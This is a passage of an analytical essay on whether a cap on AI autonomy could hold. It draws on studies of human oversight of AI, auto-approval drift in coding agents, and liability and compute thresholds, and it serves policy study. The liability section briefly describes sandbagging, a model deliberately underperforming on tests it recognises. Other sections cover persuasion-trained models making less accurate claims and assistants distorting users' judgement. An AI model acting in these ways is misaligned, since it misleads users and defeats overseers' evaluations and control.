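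The recruiters with the better AI would have been right about 85 percent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They overruled it often enough to lower their accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. These recruiters were therefore both making less effort and overruling the AI too often, which a firm could not fix just by telling them to pay more attention.

Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes the effort will find the right answer. If she would often fail even with effort, she has even less reason to try, and such failures become more common as AI gets better at hard problems.

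### When people and AI together beat either alone

The recruiters' result is typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, the number of standard deviations corrected for small samples.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI and almost entirely new experiments.

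| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second row of the 2026 analysis is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the analysis's 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

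Trials with doctors fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant benefit, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first or second opinion, but the doctors with AI still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

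In most of these experiments, researchers scored everyone against a standard fixed in advance. People who overruled a correct answer were therefore making a mistake, rather than choosing, as a person reasonably might, to accept a less accurate result in return for having the final say.

The combination did beat both partners in some experiments. In the 2024 analysis, this tended to happen when people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = +0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on both of these:

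| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human oversight adds the most on tasks where the person is better than the AI, and continuing to scale general AI will steadily reduce the number of those tasks.

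The kind of task also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They did somewhat better than either alone when creating something, such as a text or an image, though this gain could be due to chance (*g* = +0.19). People can keep the good paragraphs of an AI-written report and replace the bad ones, but when choosing between two diagnoses they have to accept or reject the AI's whole answer. In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when people and AI did different parts of a job.

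Feedback may help people learn when to trust an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the papers behind the 2024 result and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74. When the AI gave explanations and people got this feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = +0.3, with wide uncertainty). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Users of general-purpose AI also often get little feedback; a manager, for example, may never learn whether a strategy she rejected would have worked better.

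The most consistent gains come from combining separate opinions by a formula. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because the two make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. However, this method improves accuracy by taking the final decision away from any one person, so each doctor contributes to the diagnosis but does not control it.

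### Errors in an agent's finished work

People who supervise an agent usually have to check work they did not do and may not have watched. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six small tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

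Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures happened because participants did nothing. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got in each case.

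| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure was checking the wrong thing. Many participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what might be wrong with it. In five cases, participants had the evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

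More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference, so practice at delegating does not seem to replace knowledge of the work itself.

Seeing a failure also made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11, from six people, when a correct task came in between. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, although practice may explain part of this. A firm that plants errors in an agent's work to keep staff alert may therefore have to do so often, and tell staff afterwards what they missed.

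The tasks were short and some defects were much harder to find than others, so a different set of tasks would change the overall rate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most oversight experiments for using artificial checking tasks. Real work could be easier to check, because people know their own projects, or harder, because an agent may change thousands of lines at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished output cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people should supervise while the agent works. That would give them more evidence but use up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

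### Overseers who could not have found the answer

The programmers who missed defects could mostly have written the code themselves, given time. Supervising an AI is harder when it can do what the supervisor cannot. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose tests and debate the results. The system and a group of physicians worked through very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system diagnosed 83 percent correctly, while physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36 percent correctly.

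Park Jeong-min of the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) adds that there were 304 cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22 percent right. The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, so the study exaggerates the gap between the AI and the best available people. But the AI also scored 80 percent to the physicians' 47 percent on more ordinary emergency department cases, which generalists do handle.

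Suppose one of these generalists had to approve the system's diagnoses of the very hard cases, and her errors were independent of the system's. When only one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten, so she would have to choose very carefully when to overrule it.

She can still judge some things well. She can check whether the AI has the facts about the patient right and ask the patient whether a risky treatment is worth it. She can also confirm some answers she would never have thought of, such as a rare infection, by ordering a test. But she can't easily judge whether the AI has overlooked a more likely explanation, since she would have to think of it herself.

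Several aids could extend what a supervisor can check. The strongest is a formal proof that software can verify, because the supervisor then only has to confirm that the statement it proves is the one she wanted. That can still be difficult for a long program, and no one can supply such a proof for a diagnosis.

Tests work for more kinds of task, but they catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for. Dissanayake's participants nearly always made further checks after the automatic one passed, but these often missed the requirement that the code violated. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example didn't cover a particular requirement, and wrote a test for it. A list of untested requirements might have helped the others more than another passed check.

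A second AI can look for errors that the supervisor would miss, but its agreement means little if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. It also has to reach its conclusions independently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can repeat a diagnosis that a doctor mentions as though it had worked it out itself, so a doctor who asks for a second opinion may get her own back. Systems that check their own work remain hard to build well, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026).

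A second AI is probably most useful when its answer differs from the first one's, because a doctor then knows to send the case to a specialist, even if she can't tell which answer is right.

### Whether checking skills fade

The gap can also widen because people get worse at the task. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The clinics studied had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors working without the system found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

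If the AI caused this, relying on a tool that only pointed out possible growths lowered doctors' detection rate by about a fifth. But the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random. The clinics may have been busier in the second period, or may have kept the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against blaming AI alone. A study by Okumura and colleagues points away from a loss of skill, and an editorial about it is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

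The conflict may be due to differences in how doctors use the system. A doctor who searches the screen before looking at the AI's marks gets constant practice and immediate feedback, while one who waits for the marks gets neither. Even a modest loss of skill would matter for a cap on autonomy, because the cap relies on these same people to notice when the AI is wrong.

### Influence without action

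All of these studies concern questions with right answers. People also ask chat assistants about politics, relationships and what to do with their lives. Nobody can score the result in these cases, and an assistant can change what its user wants.

AI can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than model size or tailoring the argument to the person. This mildly supports the proposal, since it suggests that more capable models need not become much more persuasive unless someone deliberately makes them so. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their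 claims less accurate, and a user who had only the conversation to go on would have trouble noticing.

Some people hand over personal decisions to AI even when it doesn't try to persuade them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to identify which of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but these were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. In some, Claude wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the user apparently sent it word for word. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they could assess the potential for harm but not what happened afterwards.

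A cap on autonomy would not affect any of these conversations. Users also gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential to distort their judgement. A developer who trains an assistant to earn good ratings could therefore increase the assistant's influence over people without giving it any new permissions.

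## How autonomy grows once a system is in use

The proposal's third premise is that a cap on autonomy lasts once people are using the system. Suppose a firm starts with a strict cap, with its accountant approving every payment an AI agent proposes. After a month without a mistake, she lets payments under $500 go through automatically. Then the agent's developer releases an update that approves routine payments unless the customer turns the feature off. By the end of the year, a competitor is paying its suppliers within an hour, and the firm's owner wants to know why his payments take two days. Most of the firm's payments now go out without anyone looking at them, though nobody decided to give up control.

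*Autonomy drift* is the gradual growth in a system's independence after deployment. Users can cause it by loosening the limits, developers by changing the product, and competitors by pressuring developers to move faster. The evidence on users and product changes is fairly good for writing software, the most common use of agents. The evidence on competition is thinner.

### Users who stop approving each step

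Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how people's supervision changes with experience. Part of the study covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The rest covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from software that customers have built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot link those calls into sessions, so it cannot see what a series of them achieved.

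At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could set a session to approve every action automatically. The agent works in turns, each of which starts with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
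| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% at around 10 sessions | About 9% among more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks | 67% on complex tasks |

The "longest turns" are those at the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. Their length rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic infers that its models could already work more independently than people were letting them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". If that is right, the autonomy models exercise in practice can gradually increase for some time without any new model.

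The last row compares tasks of different difficulty, not different dates, but it suggests another way drift could happen. Suppose a firm's agents do only two kinds of task, the simplest and the complex. If 80 percent of their tool calls come from the simplest tasks, people are involved in about 83 percent of all calls. If the firm later gives the agents harder work, so that only 20 percent of calls come from the simplest tasks, the figure falls to 71 percent, although nobody has become less careful with either kind.

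### Lost oversight or a different kind of oversight

These figures may mean that people stop supervising as they get used to the agent, much as the Volvo drivers became more distracted within a month. Experienced users put twice as large a share of their sessions on auto-approve. Even they interrupt only about 9 percent of turns, and people are least involved in the most complex work, where a mistake may be hardest to spot.

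Anthropic prefers another reading, in which users move from approving to monitoring. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users' interruptions nearly doubled, when they should have fallen if those users had simply stopped paying attention. Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

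Users' reasons for interrupting give this reading some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, which was the most common reason. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But some interruptions had little to do with oversight, such as when users had enough help to continue alone.

The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the increase, and wrote that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so the staff may have been right to intervene less. To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know how often people interrupt when the agent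 is about to do something harmful, which an overall interruption rate doesn't measure.

The study has other limits:

- It covers one company's models, and the findings about experience come from one product, used overwhelmingly for programming. Code is unusually easy to test, so people may be slower to trust agents in law or medicine.
- Claude itself classified the tool calls, and Anthropic could not inspect most of the data by hand. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 87 and 67 percent are upper bounds.
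- The typical turn did not get longer. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.
- The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a larger and more varied group of users had changed the mix, since the total number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people had gone back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

The auto-approve figures also cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, so experience may explain less of the difference than it seems to.

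Later figures make drift look more likely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and the company then offered a mode in which software decides most approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were accepting 97 percent by August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval prompts, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Unlike the comparison of new and experienced users, this growth shows a change over time.

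The same users rejected plans much more often than permission prompts, turning down 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and concern something the user cares about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

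People who knew the subject well delegated more. Their messages typically set off 12 actions, compared with five for novices, which is more reassuring than if novices had delegated more. But the division between "what" and "how" doesn't keep every important decision with people, because choosing which command to run counts as "how", and one command can delete a database. Anthropic also left out sessions in which nobody converses with the agent, such as those started by another program. These sessions make up a substantial share of use, and autonomy could drift furthest in them.

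### How a chat assistant became an agent

Users loosen limits individually, but a developer can change them for everyone with an update. OpenAI, for example, released ChatGPT as a chat assistant in 2022 and later gave it the ability to act. *From Chat to Action*, a talk by Panero, an engineer on OpenAI's agent team, describes ChatGPT's development since 2024 into "a family of increasingly agentic systems".

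ChatGPT became much more autonomous on 17 July 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced that it could complete tasks on its own computer. The announcement suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the agent combined two earlier products, one that researched and wrote long reports and one that operated a web browser. It could also run code and read from services such as Google Drive. Individual subscribers and small teams got it first, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* release notes record that large organisations and universities followed on 8 August.

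More changes came in 2026:

- **22 May:** OpenAI made "workspace agents" generally available to organisations, and said they could "own entire workflows on their own". The people who build these agents can restrict what they do in each app.
- **8 June:** OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes introduced a setting for when ChatGPT must ask before it uses a connected app. Administrators can choose always, before any change, or only before important actions. The last is the default, and it lets ChatGPT read from the apps without asking.
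- **19 June:** ChatGPT could already search the workplace messaging service Slack. OpenAI now let administrators allow it to join channels, upload files and create reminders there.
- **9 July:** OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer projects, which can also run on a schedule. Users can follow its progress and approve important actions.
- **29 October:** OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* doubled the amount of work that two of its more expensive subscriptions allow agents to do.
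- **13 November:** OpenAI introduced a wallet with which the agent can pay for purchases. The user first checks the seller, the items and the total, and authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

ChatGPT kept its name and chat window as it gained the ability to act on the web. Staufer and colleagues see a risk in this for users, who may not foresee which requests will have consequences and which will only produce a harmless answer.

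OpenAI widened ChatGPT's access at nearly every step but still required a person's approval for purchases and, by default, for other important actions. The decisions people stopped making were therefore mostly smaller ones, at least by OpenAI's definition of "important".

Starting on 14 August 2026, Anthropic made approval by software, rather than by the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October it began doing the same in most of its other apps. People can switch back, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But for someone who never opens the settings, software now approves actions that the person would have been asked about before August.

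Anthropic argued for the change on safety grounds. In its own experiment, people stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while the software stopped 89 percent. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant requests for approval do not make people behave safely, but noted that the software still let 11 percent through.

If Anthropic is right, this drift made its product safer. That complicates the proposal, because a responsible developer may have good reasons to remove a cap. The approvals had kept people formally in control while protecting them very little. Replacing them reduces accidents, but it also takes away most of the individual decisions that the proposal relies on people to make.

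### Tools that read and tools that act

One company's product may not represent the wider market. Of the 30 products in the latest edition of the AI Agent Index, 24 first appeared or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. The list is weak evidence of a trend, because it includes only fairly autonomous products and the previous edition used different criteria.

The index shows how unevenly developers apply limits. Coding agents that run from a command line ask for approval before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. HubSpot, which makes business software, requires approval by default, but its agents can run without it when an event triggers them. Four of the 30 products act autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Demand for agents is also broad. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey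 survey in which 62 percent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with them.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute measured the change over time by counting tools. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a developer write a tool once and offer it to many agents. Stein collected 177,436 public tools and had a language model sort them into three groups. Some let an agent read data, some help it analyse, and some let it act, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money.

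| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that act, all makers | 27% | 65% |
| Tools that act, commercial makers | 21% | 71% |

Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to cap by listing permitted actions, since a browser can reach almost any service with a website. The number of tool packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

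These figures measure what agents can access, not how many decisions people still make. A download doesn't prove that anyone used the tool, and Stein had to assume that whoever downloaded a package used everything in it. The data also leave out tools that firms build for themselves. About 90 percent of downloads were for software and other computing work, and most tools that take actions supported jobs of medium importance. Finance was the main exception, with more tools than its high stakes would predict.

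The standard was also new in November 2024, so the early figures may reflect which tools developers wrote first more than what people wanted agents to do. Even so, a rise from about a quarter to two-thirds in 16 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly want agents to advise them.

### Delegating because rivals do

Aguirre thinks competition would push people to hand over control even if neither they nor the developers wanted it. Companies compete for customers, parties for votes and armies for advantage. He argues that as AI approaches human ability, those who delegate to it will act faster and decide better, and the rest will follow "because they cannot afford not to". Each step may feel like an improvement, but Aguirre expects the process to end with systems that people can't turn off, just as they can't turn off social media or the oil industry.

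He also thinks AI companies have a financial incentive to build agents rather than tools. He says they doubt that customers will pay thousands of dollars a year for software that makes a worker more productive, but expect a firm to pay that much to replace the worker. He quotes the start-up investor Y Combinator, which was looking for companies whose agents would "automate the work entirely".

To see how this pressure could work, suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year while their staff approve what AI agents do. If one firm drops approval, it becomes faster and wins customers from the other. If both drop it, neither wins customers, and each earns less than $10 million because more mistakes get through. The table shows one firm's earnings in each case.

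| | Its rival keeps approval | Its rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **It keeps approval** | $10 million | $4 million |
| **It drops approval** | $14 million | $8 million |

The firm earns $4 million more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and earn $8 million each, though both would have preferred to keep it and earn $10 million each.

The result changes if every firm without approval loses another $5 million to its agents' errors. A firm that dropped approval would then make $9 million instead of $10 million if the other firm kept it, or $3 million instead of $4 million if the other firm dropped it too, so both would keep their reviewers. Competition therefore erodes a cap only where a firm gains more from speed than it loses to the mistakes it has to pay for. Those losses don't include harm to other people unless someone makes the firm pay for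 it, as a law might.

Aguirre supports his account with examples rather than measurements. The students and artists he cites feel pressure to use AI because others do, which is different from pressure to stop supervising it. Anthropic's customers come closer to what he describes. Among business customers who adopted software approval, the people using it completed about 25 percent more code changes, and the robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight. The payroll company Gusto adopted software approval because constant prompts were leading its engineers to switch the checks off altogether. These examples come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and the most productive engineers may have been the first to adopt the new mode. But if software approval caused even part of the 25 percent increase, a firm that insists on manual approval completes noticeably fewer code changes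 than it otherwise could.

### Firms that kept or restored approval

Some firms seem to have moved the other way. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. They asked whether organisations let agents change live systems after automated tests, without human review. Among organisations that used autonomous agents, the share that already did so for some changes or were preparing to within a year fell from 75 percent in July 2026 to 56 percent in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

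That is a very large change for one month. Different people answered each time, all of them readers or panel members who chose to take part, and only 140 answered in August. More of the August group had the final say over buying AI, but that doesn't explain the fall, which was even steeper among those buyers, from 88 to 61 percent. The question also covered both current practice and plans, so some firms may have shelved a plan without withdrawing any permission they had already given. In August, 32 percent still allowed some unreviewed changes.

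The firms had a reason for caution. Of those that tested their AI before release, 61 percent said that at least one agent or feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the past year. The surveys do not show that these failures caused the change. If they did, that would fit the example of the two firms, since a business that bears the losses from its agents' mistakes has a reason to keep its reviewers.

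Anthropic's February study is also somewhat reassuring about agents in general. About 80 percent of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Both figures are probably overestimates, for the reason already given, and they cover a single moment, so they can't show whether safeguards were becoming more or less common.

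The evidence counts against the third premise for the strictest cap, in which a person approves every step. Many programmers stopped approving every step as soon as they had the choice, and the developer then made the replacement the default. Approval has lasted better for decisions that are rare, consequential and easy to understand, such as a purchase or a plan. People still reject many plans, and OpenAI still requires users' approval before its agent spends their money.

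A cap on only those decisions would require much less human review. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8 percent of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. At that rate, a firm whose agents take 2,000 actions a day would have 16 to review. At 30 seconds each, that would take eight minutes, compared with almost 17 hours for all 2,000. The firm would still need a reliable way to pick out the 16. It would also have to watch for harm that builds up from small steps. If an agent slightly altered the accounts every day, the cap would not cover those changes, because each could be reversed if someone noticed in time.

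## What it would take to make a cap hold

Users, developers and competitors all have reasons to loosen a voluntary limit, so a lasting cap probably needs an enforced rule. Whoever writes that rule has to say what it forbids, find something to measure, and be able to act on the measurement before much harm is done. Aguirre would rely on liability and limits on computation, while engineers who run agents mostly limit the agents' permissions.

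### Making developers pay

Aguirre would impose strict liability on companies that build or run systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, so they would owe compensation for harm even if nobody could show that they had been careless. Liability would be "joint and several", meaning the companies responsible for a system would be liable together and would have to divide the bill among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer whose system was weak, narrow or passive could claim an exemption and face ordinary liability, under which victims in the United States usually have to prove fault.

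Suppose a developer would earn $50 million a year more from an agent than from a passive version of the same model, but the agent has a 1 in 20 chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If victims must prove fault and can do so only one time in ten, the developer expects to pay $10 million a year, so it sells the agent. Under strict liability it expects to pay $100 million, so it sells the passive version. But if the developer has only $500 million to lose, its expected loss under strict liability falls to $25 million, and it sells the agent. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest harms. Aguirre accepts that it is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and wants it mainly because legislators could introduce it faster than full regulation.

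The incentive also works only if a passive version can be built. A leading chat assistant would not qualify, because the system must stay passive "even under modest modification". A legislator would have to define "modest" in numbers. For example, the law might give testers two weeks, $100,000 of computing and permission to retrain the model. The system would count as passive if they could not get it to finish a fixed share of day-long tasks. A model that recognises the test might also perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still lists tests that can withstand sandbagging as a research priority.

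Aguirre suggests two ways to build a passive system. A developer could train a "myopic" model that plans badly, though this would also make the model somewhat less general. Or the developer could build an oracle that avoids questions about what to do, but anyone able to retrain the oracle could probably remove that behavior.

Another of his exemptions would cover many agents. It applies to any model whose developer trains and runs it below a threshold at least ten times lower than his compute caps, so the training threshold could be as high as 10^26 operations. The developer only has to supply credible estimates. Because one exemption is enough, a highly autonomous agent could escape strict liability even if it isn't passive.

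A developer could also claim an exemption by guaranteeing that its system is safe and controllable. Few developers of leading models could honestly claim this exemption soon. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

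### What a compute cap would catch

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The forum user backslashN adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Some of these models were among the most capable of the year, but Aguirre's ban starts at 10^27 operations.

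The disclosure affects lower thresholds too. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic treated 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point for regulation when it backed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, but has proposed 10^25 since June 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

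| Training threshold | Who has proposed it, and for what | Claude models of 2026 above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Aguirre, for a ban | None known |
| 10^26 | Aguirre, as the highest possible limit for his liability exemption; Anthropic, as its earlier starting point | A minority |
| 10^25 | Aguirre, for reporting to a regulator; Anthropic, since June 2026 | More, but Anthropic has not said how many |

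Aguirre's ban might still cover later models. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Other companies may already use more than Anthropic, but they mostly keep their figures secret.

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed cap on computation. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If leading models followed the same trend, an ability that took 10^27 operations in 2025 would take about 10^25 in 2030, since 2.5⁵ is about 98. He would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate, but the agency would then have to supervise smaller and smaller groups of computers.

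Aguirre's limit on running a system, 10^20 operations per second, is also far above what one agent needs. By his conversion, it corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, which are common AI chips. The limit would affect only a very large model or a very large number of agents that regulators counted as one system.

Measuring computation may be easier than interpreting the measurement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work for auditors. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but they argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. Their scheme tracks how a company divides its computing between research and other uses, but an error of that size would hardly matter for a cap whose threshold is set in powers of ten.

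The more serious problem is that training computation doesn't measure autonomy. An oracle and an agent might take the same number of operations to train. A compute cap restrains generality and intelligence, which the proposal to cap only autonomy would let grow. Under that proposal, a compute threshold could determine which developers have to follow the rules, but something else would have to limit what their systems do.

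Limits based on pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) considers in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, have the same weakness. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Developers teach much of the skill of working alone after pretraining, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in latent autonomy.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out another drawback of such limits in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If developers keep finding better methods that they aren't allowed to use, whoever breaks or lifts the limit can catch up very quickly. A cap on autonomy has a similar problem. Models' underlying ability to act on their own keeps growing while the cap is in place, so removing it after five years would release far more autonomy at once than removing it after one. Larsen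 et al. still favour imperfect limits because the delay gives people time to prepare.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can retrain the model, give it a new scaffold and run it without approval. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. The length of task that leading models can finish has been doubling about every 131 days. If downloadable models are also 3 to 12 months behind on long tasks, they can finish tasks between one-seventh and three-fifths as long as those the leading models can finish.

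Aguirre would give downloadable models no special treatment. He wants regulators to assume that users will remove any safeguard they can, and that closed models will spread too unless their developers can give very strong assurance of security. Under those assumptions, a downloadable model can meet the cap only if its latent autonomy is low.

Developers might try to produce that low autonomy by filtering the training data, which is currently the safeguard users find hardest to undo. Filtering suits dangerous knowledge because an engineer can search for documents about a pathogen and leave them out. Persistence is much harder to filter because ordinary programs, proofs and repair manuals all contain examples of someone noticing a mistake and trying again. A model trained without those examples would probably be much less useful generally.

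Controlling hardware would leave regulators some influence over what people do with downloaded models. Aguirre proposes AI chips that need regular permission from a remote "governor", who could turn off a model by withholding that permission. He would require this for clusters capable of 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s. But many large downloadable models run on one or two servers with eight chips each. The requirement might stop someone from running thousands of unsupervised agents, but would not stop them from running a few.

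### Limiting an agent's permissions

When a model stays on a company's own computers, its permissions are easier to inspect than its latent autonomy. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten principles for managing agents, based on industry practice, research and existing rules. Three of them restrict autonomy most directly.

**Least privilege** is a long-standing rule of computer security that gives a program only the access its task requires. A payment agent might be allowed to pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 each and lose its access once it has paid the month's invoices. The companion report treats this as part of designing the agent, before anyone uses it. The limit works even when nobody is watching, and it reduces the damage a careless approval can do.

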